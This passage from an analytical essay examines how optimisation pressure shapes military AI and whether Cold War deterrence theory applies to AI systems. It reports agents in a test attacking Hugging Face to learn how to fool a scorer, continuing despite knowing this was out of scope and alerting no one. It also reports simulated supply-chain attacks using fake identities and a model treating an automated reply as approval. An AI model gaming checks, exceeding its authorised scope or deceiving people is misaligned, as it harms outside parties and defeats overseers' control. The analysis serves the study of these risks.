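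At the start of the illustration, one more unit of effect adds about 0.11 to true value and displaces a unit of restraint worth about 0.06, so effect is the right proxy at that point. At an even split, both are worth the same, and the commander should stop. In theory, combining regular revision with a machine that leaves unmentioned attributes alone leads to the best possible state, but it requires the demanding assumptions of both remedies.

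Revising a machine's objective works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up and does not interfere with their attempts to revise it. The first condition is awkward for armed forces, which buy these systems largely to act before an enemy can respond. That speed also gives their own commanders less time to notice that an objective has stopped serving them.

### Training, search and competition

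Some of the pressure comes from training by reward. Developers run a model through a task many times and strengthen whatever scored well, including behaviour they would have rejected if they had seen it. OpenAI describes one such case in its technical report on a break-in by its own agents in July 2026. An agent had to recreate a piece of software by testing inputs against a hidden copy. It found a way to reach the hidden copy, reproduced it exactly and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run.

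Optimisation pressure also comes from search during use, when a system considers many possible plans and keeps the ones that look best. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a demonstration by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI gave models the goal of taking control of part of a well-defended simulated company network, with no hints about method. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

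Breaking in was the task, so the models stayed within bounds in that account. But a configuration mistake had left an entry point AISI had not intended, and a system able to work through possibilities for hours is more likely to find such mistakes. The same thoroughness helps it find gaps in an objective. The test was easier than a real intrusion would be, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network.

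Competition adds pressure even if no engineer rewards the wrong thing. An air force might compare two planning aids in exercises and buy the one that wins more often. Exercises kill no civilians and usually end before a foreign government has decided how to respond. If one aid wins slightly more often because it takes less care over civilian deaths and foreign reactions, the air force will buy it without intending to choose a less careful system. Choosing aids by their results in battle has much the same effect, since the results of a strike are visible within hours and its political consequences may take months.

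Rivalry makes each side reluctant to ease this pressure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two states can each buy either a cautious system or an aggressive one. If only one side buys the aggressive system, it gains 3 and the other loses 3. Each aggressive system also carries a risk of accidents, which lowers each side's payoff by 1.

| | Rival cautious | Rival aggressive |
|---|---|---|
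| **Own system cautious** | 0 | −4 |
| **Own system aggressive** | 2 | −2 |

The numbers are the payoffs to the side making the choice. The aggressive system's payoff is higher by 2 whatever the rival does. Both sides therefore buy it and end up at −2, though both would have preferred 0. The result depends on whether the military advantage outweighs the accident risk that the owner bears. If that risk lowered the owner's payoff by more than 3, the cautious system would be the better choice even against an aggressive rival.

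The January strategy ranks the risk of moving too slowly above that of imperfect alignment, which amounts to a judgement that the advantage is larger. Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) quotes similar rhetoric from national leaders, with Xi Jinping calling for mastery of all core AI technologies and Donald Trump promising "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI. It also cites an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023.

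Analysts disagree about how much a state would lose by being careful. The AI Now Institute calls the arms-race narrative unsubstantiated and says people use it to justify deploying military AI below the safety standards that once governed technologies such as nuclear systems. Scharre (2026) supports the Pentagon's emphasis on speed but thinks bureaucracy, slow procurement and military culture hold back adoption, rather than ethics policies. If he is right, skipping safeguards gives a smaller advantage than the rhetoric suggests, and a state could test more without falling behind. A government that believes it is in a race may still see the extra testing as too risky.

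### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-documented case of a system pursuing a score by unwanted means comes from a civilian laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one specified flaw. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

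Some tasks appear to have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been answered correctly by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. Some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and others joined in.

METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

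METR concluded that the agents attacked another company more to learn how the test's automated scorer worked than to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that a scorer would also check whether they had used the permitted flaw, and they wanted to find out how to fool that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

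OpenAI's report gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. The two accounts overlap. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants, and they identified the scorer as the main focus for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture.

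The written instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One acknowledged this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, and one refused to take part. METR found no case of an agent trying to alert a human. The incomplete specification was in the agents' earlier training, not in these instructions. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by means it would have forbidden.

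Pressure at the time of use also mattered. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason and when their tasks were harder. Unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. According to OpenAI's summary of the incident, the research model behind most of the activity was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour did not require an unusually large model.

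Simple score maximisation does not explain why agents gave up their own chances of passing to run experiments that might help others. OpenAI thinks the agents learned to improvise teamwork while training with an official collaboration tool, and that this habit spread to settings where the tool was switched off. If so, the behaviour is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to specification gaming.

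People also had chances to intervene. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report describes signs that the company missed or did not act on. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents that were already using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff at OpenAI, which had built the model, advised that there was no need to stop the run. Regular revision of an objective depends on people recognising such warnings.

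### The British simulations

AISI later examined similar behaviour in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI gave models a security test and watched whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Its methods included using fake identities to deceive software developers and argue against accurate security reviews.

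AISI then reworded the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

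Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent may partly reflect older models failing at attacks they began. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, so skill at completing attacks is unlikely to explain the whole rise. A larger doubt is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. AISI concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

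AISI had its own incident earlier, during a cyber test that compared two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. According to IT Brief UK, AISI attributed the incident to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective. OpenAI also mentioned persistence in its account, and armed forces would probably want that quality in a cyber agent.

### What carries over to military systems

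None of these tests involved a military system, and the percentages do not measure how often one would misbehave. OpenAI and AISI had also switched off safeguards that ordinary users would meet. After the July incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's software and instructions in the same test could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company's figure is preliminary, but it suggests that the setting matters a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) has published the broader objection that some warnings about military AI rest on tests that do not resemble responsible use.

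The objection is stronger for some military systems than for others. An office assistant at a headquarters could keep most of the civilian safeguards, but an offensive cyber agent could not do its job with safeguards that block hacking. Its owner would have to replace those with narrower ones that permit attacks only on certain networks. The agents in both the July incident and the British simulations broke this kind of limit on scope.

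War would also produce orders that cannot be carried out as given. An agent might be told to disable an air-defence network that turns out to be unreachable. Its commanders would want it to stop and report, but the July agents kept looking for another route and found one through a company that had nothing to do with their task. A military agent might find one through a hospital or a neutral country's telephone network. A military operator might supervise more closely than OpenAI did, or give the agent less time and fewer connections, but these tests cannot show whether it would do so under the pressure of a war.

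### Newer models that misbehave less

Optimisation pressure does not always widen the gap between what people want and what a system does. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the model with the worst result in the British simulations, is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In realistic browsing and workplace tests, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions, losing data or getting around controls. OpenAI also reports in Astra's system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that it is better at staying within its authorised scope. Astra is the more capable model, so capability and good behaviour improved together on these measures.

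These are a developer's claims about its own product. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out independent findings that undercut these claims, although the system card describes those findings. Both sets of results could be right, because a model may behave better across thousands of ordinary tasks and worse in a long, difficult cyber task with its safeguards off. For a military buyer, the average may matter less than the rare case, because a single attack on the wrong network could start a crisis.

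The improvement is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a fixed proxy that the machine optimises harder, whereas developers change the proxy from one model to the next. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from its initial training data to how the company graded it during reinforcement learning. Changing the grading revises the specified objective, which is the second remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse. More optimisation pressure on an unchanged objective should eventually make its omissions more harmful, but a stronger model trained on a better objective can still be safer than its predecessor.

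After the July incident, OpenAI was able to search millions of past runs for misconduct. Armed forces could run a similar search, but they would have less to learn from. They have a small number of wars and their exercises, which leave out much of what they need to know.

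## The assumptions of Cold War deterrence about the party being deterred

A military system that pursues an incomplete objective endangers its owner's rivals as well as its owner, and the rivals will want to deter it. Classical theory explains how to do that to a human government. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, described the aim in 1946. The military had so far existed mainly to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them", a line that the Modern War Institute at West Point quotes in an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence. An army strong enough to win a war can do so whatever the enemy wants. To avert one with a threat, it has to influence somebody else's decision, which the theory expects to work under six conditions:

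1. There is an identifiable decision-maker.
2. The decision-maker values something that a threat can reach.
3. The decision-maker weighs the threat before acting.
4. The decision-maker reads signals roughly as the sender meant them.
5. The decision-maker has time to choose and controls its own forces.
6. The retaliation it faces will survive a first strike.

*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020) has a shorter list of three conditions: rationality on both sides, an adversary that believes in the defender's capacity and resolve, and a threat that the adversary understands. In the longer list, items 1 to 3 concern the party that receives the threat, and items 4 to 6 concern the circumstances in which it has to respond. A machine raises doubts about both, but the doubts about the party are more basic, because clear signals and survivable missiles are little use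 against a machine that gives no weight to retaliation.

### An identifiable decision-maker

Schelling liked to explain deterrence with individuals, such as drivers at a junction or a parent and a disobedient child, but in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on coercion, he warns that a government does not reach a decision as a person does. Its decisions depend on party structures, bureaucracy and lines of command as well as on individuals' private fears. The people most sensitive to a threat may have no authority, and those in authority may have nothing to gain by giving way. "Hitler was uncoercible; some of his generals were not," he writes, but the generals' plot failed. Japan's surrender in 1945 resulted as much from shifts of power inside the government as from changes of mind.

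Cold War deterrence assumed that the party being deterred could control the behavior in question. This assumption held best when the superpowers faced each other directly. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington had to persuade only the Soviet government, which could order its ships to turn round. In Vietnam, control was less certain. When the United States began bombing the North in 1965, it wanted Hanoi to rein in the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in the South. Schelling suspected that American officials did not know how much control Hanoi had over the insurgents, and that Hanoi might not know either. Washington may therefore have been demanding a result without knowing which actions would produce it.

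A state that threatens a rival over the behaviour of the rival's AI could be in much the same position. The rival government may want to comply without knowing which instruction would make the system stop. It also shares the decision with others. A contractor's engineers chose what training would reward, an officer wrote the orders, and the model selected the act. Perhaps none of these people wanted the strike that the threatening state objects to. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that the party to deter may be the private firm developing the system, whose interests may differ from its government's.

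An adversary can still address its threat to the government, and usually will, but it cannot assume that the government will find the cause of the system's behaviour in time. The British inquiry into the Tornado shot down in March 2003 did not report until the following year, even though the software involved followed rules that engineers had written by hand.

### Something to lose

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force works "against weeds or floods as well as against armies", because it depends only on being strong enough. The power to hurt works only on a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose, and whoever makes the threat needs to know what the victim treasures. In Schelling's example, a bulldozer can force its way through traffic, but the driver of an ordinary car can only threaten a collision. He has to hope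 that the other driver values his car or his limbs, sees the danger and can steer, so Schelling concludes that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle".

During the Cold War each superpower had cities that the other could destroy, so both had something to lose, but how much loss would deter them was guesswork. The journalist Richard Rovere thought that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter anyone but a madman, even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that almost none of the bombers would survive to retaliate, and that any damage they did would be very small compared with what Russia had already suffered. He also complained of "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies", the habit of planning for the attack that would suit the West best. In the basic condition, C is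 the victim's own valuation of the damage, which outsiders can badly misjudge.

The same damage can also matter differently at different levels of one state. Schelling's example is the bombing of London in 1940, which was pure violence to Londoners but a source of inefficiency to Churchill's government, because it disrupted transport and made people late for work. A few casualties were not going to change the government's policy.

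The outcomes a trained system treats as losses depend on its training. Suppose an air-defence model's reward fell whenever it lost a radar or fired an interceptor. A threat to the radars could then affect its choices, but a threat to bomb the capital could not, unless the bombing would also make it lose radars, for instance by cutting off their electricity.

Even careful designers can leave retaliation out of a system's objective. Exercises seldom include it, and an objective that counts losses only over a short period will miss retaliation that comes the next day. In principle, an adversary could discover what the system does count and threaten that, but this would require knowledge of the learned objective that even the system's owner may lack.

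### Weighing the threat before acting

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) assumes that the parties consciously calculate their advantage and have a consistent set of values. He calls this a serious restriction but adopts it because it is productive for theory, and he leaves open whether the results will resemble actual behaviour or caricature it. He notes that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. For a threat to work on a child, the child has to hear it through the noise, understand it and have the self-discipline to act on it.

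Later scholars thought the restriction weakened the theory more than Schelling acknowledged. In 1979, according to Lonergan, Robert Jervis divided research on deterrence into three waves, the last of which tested the theory against evidence and questioned its assumptions about rationality. Lebow and Stein's *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989) lists four things that theories of deterrence generally assume about a would-be attacker: that it is instrumentally rational, that it takes risks to maximise its gains, that domestic politics does not constrain it, and that it knows whether it is the challenger or the defender. The paper argues that empirical studies contradict these assumptions. In a separate essay, Lebow called deterrence an inherently and seriously flawed strategy and said that reformulating the theory would not fix it.

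In her introduction to a 2020 edition of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), Anne-Marie Slaughter defends him, saying he never assumed perfect rationality. He wanted strategists to prepare for "a nervous, hot-headed, frightened, desperate decision" at the height of a crisis as well as a cool one.

The Cold War record does not settle whether deterrence worked. Lebow and Stein write in *Deterrence and the Cold War* that most strategists believe American nuclear weapons restrained the Soviet Union, while critics regard the weapons as a root cause of the conflict. Successful deterrence is hard to prove because the deterred action never happens. As Schelling remarked, the Russians never had to agree that NATO had kept them out of Western Europe, and nobody can be sure that it did.

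Human leaders fall short of the standard that deterrence theory sets, and a machine might sometimes do better. Schelling wrote that the First World War went on as mechanically as if computers had been running it, and added that computers might have learned more quickly from experience. But even a frightened leader who misjudges a threat usually has some stake in avoiding the damage, while a system may have none if nobody included the damage in its objective.

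### A weight on retaliation

The basic condition can include this difference. Let w be the weight that a system's objective gives to retaliation against its own state. At w = 1 the damage counts as much as it would for the state's leaders. The system acts when

G > w × p × C.

The stakes below are the same as in the earlier example, with a gain of G = 10 and a retaliation probability of p = 0.3.

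| Weight (w) | Threatened damage (C) | w × p × C | The system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | holds back |
| 0.2 | 100 | 6 | acts |
| 0.2 | 200 | 12 | holds back |
| 0.05 | 200 | 3 | acts |
| 0 | any amount | 0 | acts |

At w = 0.2, doubling the threatened damage restores deterrence. At w = 0.05, the threatened damage would have to exceed 667, nearly seven times the original. At w = 0, no threat deters, however large or credible.

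Unlike the size of a threat, its credibility has a fixed upper limit, because p cannot exceed 1. With C = 100 and w = 0.2, an adversary would have to raise p from 0.3 to more than 0.5 to deter an attack. If w is below 0.1, retaliation of that size would not deter an attack even if it were certain.

The product of w and p can also be low because either factor is low. An adversary that sees a system attack therefore cannot tell from the attack alone whether the system's objective gave retaliation little weight or the system estimated that retaliation was unlikely. The usual response to disbelief is to repeat the warning or move forces into view, which may raise p but does not change w.

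The error can also go the other way, for example if training makes a system so averse to provocation that w = 5. A 3 per cent chance of retaliation would then be enough to stop it, because 5 × 0.03 × 100 is 15. An adversary that discovered this could coerce the system with threats it had almost no intention of carrying out.

Engineers do not set w directly. A language model contains no single number for its aversion to retaliation, and the prospect of retaliation may strongly affect its choices in one situation and have no effect in another. G may also be wrong if the objective rewards destroying targets when doing so gains the state little. The inequality is mainly useful for distinguishing a threat to which the system gives little weight from one to which it assigns a low probability of being carried out.

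It also suggests that *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* goes too far in arguing that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply. When w is close to 1, the old inequality still gives the same answer as before, and a low w also describes some human leaders. The article concedes that its discussion is largely speculative, because nobody had yet seen how AI would affect real-world deterrence or crises.

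### The state as the party to deter

The best reply to the argument so far is that a threat need only work on the people who own the machine, not on the machine itself. American threats only had to frighten Soviet leaders, who then had every reason to keep their missiles under control. On this view, leaders who fear retaliation will restrain their AI-enabled systems for the same reason, and w hardly matters.

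The reply has its own arithmetic. Let B be the military benefit that leaders expect from a system, and q the probability that it will carry out an attack they do not want. Leaving aside any gain from that attack, they should keep the system in service only if

B > q × p × C.

With B = 1, p = 0.3 and C = 100, the owner should tolerate q up to about 3 per cent. If the adversary doubles C, the limit falls to under 2 per cent. A larger threat can therefore make the owner more careful even if the system has w = 0. Biden and Xi's agreement that humans should keep control over nuclear decisions is some evidence that leaders reason this way when the damage would be greatest.

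But leaders can restrain a system properly only if they have a reasonable estimate of q. If they believe it is 1 per cent and it is really 5 per cent, they will keep a system they would reject if they knew the truth. Tests are a poor guide to rare failures under wartime conditions. War also raises the benefit of having the system. At B = 5, leaders should tolerate q up to about 17 per cent, so they will accept more risk when the adversary may be least willing to excuse a mistake.

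Leaders can also use a machine as an excuse. Schelling describes a driver who nudges another car to see whether it will give way, and who loses less face if it doesn't by blaming "an impetuous chauffeur". Leaders who expect to blame a machine may think retaliation less likely, which lowers p in their calculation and makes them less careful. The adversary could remove the excuse by announcing that it will treat everything a system does as its owner's decision, but it would then be under pressure to retaliate for a genuine accident.

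A Modern War Institute essay observes that nuclear security ultimately depends on controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, whereas AI safety also requires controlling the system. The essay is mainly about superintelligence, but the point applies to much less capable systems. Fear of retaliation gives leaders a motive to restrain a system, but their ability to do so depends on where a human can intervene between its objective and its actions.

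### A planning aid

With a planning aid, an officer reads the recommendations and makes the final decision on whether to issue an order. If the adversary made a new threat that morning, the officer can take it into account and drop the plan.

The weakness is that the officer's estimate of the threat may come from the aid. Suppose the expected loss from retaliation is 30, but the aid weights retaliation at 0.2 and so shows a loss of 6. A leader who trusts that figure will compare it with a gain of 10 and approve the attack. The aid may also have discarded the cautious plans before anyone saw the list. In the reported case of the Chinese ship, humans approved every step, but the information they had read was wrong.

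Commanders can guard against this with fairly little effort by asking people who have not seen the aid's output how the adversary is likely to respond. Lonergan cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to be most useful for streamlining some organisation, planning and logistics, and do not expect it to replace human judgement in the fog of war. If armies use AI that way, threats against their leaders should remain mostly effective.

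### A cyber agent with standing authority

Standing authority lets an agent break into any network on an approved list without asking each time. The last human decision comes when a commander signs the list, which could be months before the attack. Fear of retaliation can influence that decision. A commander might leave out a rival's power stations, or remove them later when relations worsen.

A threat made during a crisis takes more steps to affect the agent, because somebody has to turn it into a new instruction and the agent then has to follow it. The agent might not always do so. In the British simulations, GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked software outside an explicit list of permitted systems. A person might also be watching the agent's activity and be able to stop it, but OpenAI's staff had that chance before the July intrusion and let the run continue.

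Lonergan notes that the great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in particular contexts. Deterring a specific attack requires somebody on the other side to call it off, but leaders who have let an AI agent choose targets may not know that it is preparing the attack, and may honestly deny it.

The reply is therefore only partly convincing for cyber agents. It works for slow disputes, in which commanders have time to revise the list, but works poorly if an agent can enter a sensitive network between reviews.

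### A drone force cut off from command

If jamming cuts the link to a drone force, no human can intervene in how it pursues its objective. Leaders' fear of retaliation can then affect the drones' behavior only through decisions made before launch, such as where the drones may fly, what they may attack and what they do when the link fails.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how much deterrence can depend on communications. After the American navy set up its blockade, the Soviet government had about 48 hours to tell its merchant ships whether to risk a collision. Schelling stresses that modern communications made this possible, and writes that if the ships could not have been recalled, the blockade would have been a preparation for an inevitable engagement. A jammed drone force cannot be recalled either. If the adversary did the jamming to defend itself, it cut the only channel through which its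 threats could still have stopped the attack.

This case is mostly hypothetical for now, because pilots in Ukraine still select the target before AI guidance takes over. A force that chose new targets after losing contact would strike targets that no human had selected.

The owner of an autonomous drone force could restore some restraint by programming the drones to return home or hold their fire when the communications link drops, but an enemy could then defeat the whole force by jamming it. Commanders buy autonomous drones largely because they expect jamming, so they have a strong reason to reject that safeguard. A leader would have to overrule them in peacetime to prepare for a crisis that might never come.

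### Lonergan's doubts about transformation

Lonergan thinks there is a great deal of hype about AI's effect on deterrence, particularly among technologists. One of her examples is the claim by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, another sceptical essay, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that artificial general intelligence will bring "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage".

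She answers that "deterrence" and "military AI" each cover many different things. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than nuclear weapons, and its effects will depend on which capability a state adds it to and whom the state is trying to deter. It might help governments understand each other's intentions by improving intelligence analysis, provided the data and algorithms are reliable. She also cites Edward Geist, who thinks AI may help the side hiding its forces by making deception more effective.

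She also finds that the same property can both help and harm deterrence. Delegating decisions to machines may make a threat more credible. But as Schelling says, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with the assurance "And if you stop I won't." An adversary that doubts whether anyone can call the machines off has less reason to stop.

Lonergan argues persuasively that AI will not abolish deterrence or transform it uniformly. The planning aid, the cyber agent and the drone force support her argument, because the same low w is fairly easy to correct in the first and very hard in the last. She does not show, or claim to show, that the effects will be small. She presents her conclusions as propositions for others to test, and she considers only technology that existed in November 2025. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company that nobody had told them to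 attack, so a cyber agent that picks its own targets is less speculative than it was when she wrote. Experience could also improve matters, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's relationship with stability may change as people learn more about these systems.

### Denial when the weight is low

Lonergan leaves open when denial would be more effective than punishment. A low w favours denial, because the prospect of punishment affects the system's decisions only through w, whereas denial makes the attack itself less likely to succeed.

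Let s be the probability that an attack succeeds, and k the value the objective assigns to what the attempt uses up, such as missiles or drones. A system with w = 0 attacks when s × G > k. Suppose G = 10 and k = 2. If s is 0.8, the expected gain is 8 and the system attacks. If better air defences reduce s to 0.1, the expected gain falls to 1 and the system does not attack. This works only if the objective counts both success and the resources used, which an army is unlikely to leave out, and if the system's estimate of s reflects the new defences.

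If the estimate is wrong, or the system attacks regardless of the odds, the defences may still stop it. Schelling would call that defence rather than deterrence, since nothing has persuaded the attacker to hold back. That may be good enough for the defender, whereas retaliating after a threat of punishment has failed does not undo the attack.

Denial is harder when an attack takes few resources. If k is 0.5 instead of 2, a one-in-ten chance of success makes the attack worthwhile, and the defender has to get s below 0.05. A blocked system may also look for another way to its goal, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A defender that protects only the obvious target may divert the attack to a hospital or a civilian network with weaker protection.

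States cannot deter nuclear attack by denial on the scale that would matter, so they still have to rely on the threat of punishment. That threat therefore has to work on human leaders who can still stop the launch.

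## Survivable forces and automated retaliation

Fear of nuclear retaliation can restrain leaders only while they believe the other side could still retaliate after being attacked. One view is therefore that stability does not require either side to know the exact objectives of the other's AI-enabled systems, as long as both have missiles that would survive any attack.

This could work because a large enough threatened loss can deter a system even if its weight on retaliation, w, is small. With a gain of 10 and a retaliation probability of 0.3, as before, a threatened loss of 100 deters the system only if w is above 0.33. If the retaliation is nuclear and the loss is 10,000, w only has to be above 0.0033. A defender that can inflict the larger loss can therefore be badly wrong about the other side's objectives and still deter it.

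Survivable forces also reduce the pressure to guess at a rival's intentions. Suppose a rival's drones gather near a submarine base, and nobody can tell whether the rival's leaders ordered this or a planning aid suggested it to save fuel. A government with other submarines safely at sea can wait to find out, but one whose whole force is in the base may feel it has to act on the worst interpretation.

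This protection does not extend to a system with w = 0 or to an accidental launch, and it may not last if AI helps a rival find the missiles.

### Why secure states have less reason to automate

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, applies this view to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He starts from the caution of leaders, who want to control escalation themselves, and of armed forces, which want weapons that work. Both would find it hard to trust a model that detects missile launches, because there is almost no record of real nuclear attacks and engineers would have to train it on simulated ones.

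In return for the risk, automation offers speed, and uncrewed bombers or submarines could stay out for months. The extra speed is of little use to a state that expects its forces to survive, since it could retaliate the next day, but it is much more useful to one that expects to lose its leaders or missiles in the first half-hour. Horowitz concludes that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways.

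Governments can disagree about whether the same automated launch system is reckless or prudent. Suppose accidents caused by the system add 1 percentage point to the chance of nuclear war in a crisis. The system also makes retaliation more certain, which may discourage the rival from attacking.

| | Chance of attack without the system | Chance of attack with it | Total chance of war with it |
|---|---|---|---|
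| **Secure state** | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| **Insecure state** | 5% | 1% | 2% |

Automating retaliation would make war eleven times as likely for the secure state. It would cut the insecure state's risk of war from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, so the insecure state has a reason to automate even if it accounts honestly for accidents. But if the accident risk were really 5 percentage points, automating would leave the insecure state worse off too, and it has no good way to measure the risk of such a rare failure.

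Horowitz sees some signs of this pattern. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of the nuclear system. Russia, which believes its conventional forces are weaker, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may also be tempted to automate. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview, makes the same distinction between the United States, which does not need an automated nuclear chain of command, and Russia, which does.

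Horowitz also argues that autocrats distrust their own soldiers and may want fewer people between themselves and a launch. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so their cases fit either explanation. China may eventually provide a better test. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), it has roughly 600 warheads and is on course for about 1,500 by 2035. If confidence in retaliation matters most, China's interest in automation should fall as its force grows. Horowitz calls this an empirical question and says there is not yet enough evidence to settle it.

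### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Several nuclear powers put missiles on trucks so that an attacker cannot know where to aim. Drones could watch for these trucks continuously, and algorithms could combine the drones' video with other intelligence fast enough to follow the trucks almost in real time. At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to detect missile submarines passing through. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean programme set out to build ocean datasets and train algorithms to track better than people do.

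Horowitz doubts that this will soon make a disarming strike practical. An attacker that finds a launcher still has to pass its location to a weapon, and the weapon takes time to arrive. If a truck carrying the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour during a missile's 30-minute flight, the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it. That is an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres, although roads and terrain would narrow it down.

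The attacker also has to succeed against nearly all the launchers at once. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, at least one would survive about 63 per cent of the time. A flaw that affected every launcher, such as a weakness that let the attacker break into the network directing them, would greatly improve the attacker's odds.

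Submarines are even harder to find. Stefanick (2025) writes that American missile submarines can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and that hunting them would be enormously expensive and the result highly uncertain. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but Horowitz thinks that even there a navy would need so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as better AI. Underwater drones have limited power, and sea water makes it hard for them to transmit what they find.

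The most recent detailed study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, could improve detection. He expects the improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

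By contrast, *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020) forecasts that the oceans will probably be transparent by the 2050s. The forecast comes from a model that combines many judgements about the evidence, and the school describes it as inherently subjective. It is partly compatible with Sanchez's forecast, since neither gives a government much reason to expect its submarines to become visible in the next few years.

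A faster route would require AI to speed up the whole contest between hiding and finding. In a personal blog post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that a state with a large enough lead in AI could answer each of the defender's countermeasures before the defender thought of another, and estimates that this would take two to five years after the state gained the lead. No demonstration supports this argument, and the state would still have to build and place the sensors. But Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and the related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

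### Fear of being found

A state responds both to published studies and to its guesses about what its rival has built in secret. A rival that can follow a submarine has good reason not to reveal it. Horowitz, in separate testimony on China (2026), notes that the United States and its allies have long had the advantage in submarines and in hunting them. Chinese planners could reasonably worry about a new American sensor they have not seen.

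A worried government can build more submarines, but that takes years. It can change its launch procedures much sooner. One option is launch on warning, or firing after sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land. Another is pre-delegation, which gives commanders authority in advance to launch if they lose contact with the leadership. Horowitz thinks that fear of a very fast conventional defeat could push states towards both.

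Either change makes it important again to understand a rival's actions. A government that plans to launch on warning has only minutes to decide what a rival's movements mean, and the rival's own commanders may not know why their system chose those movements.

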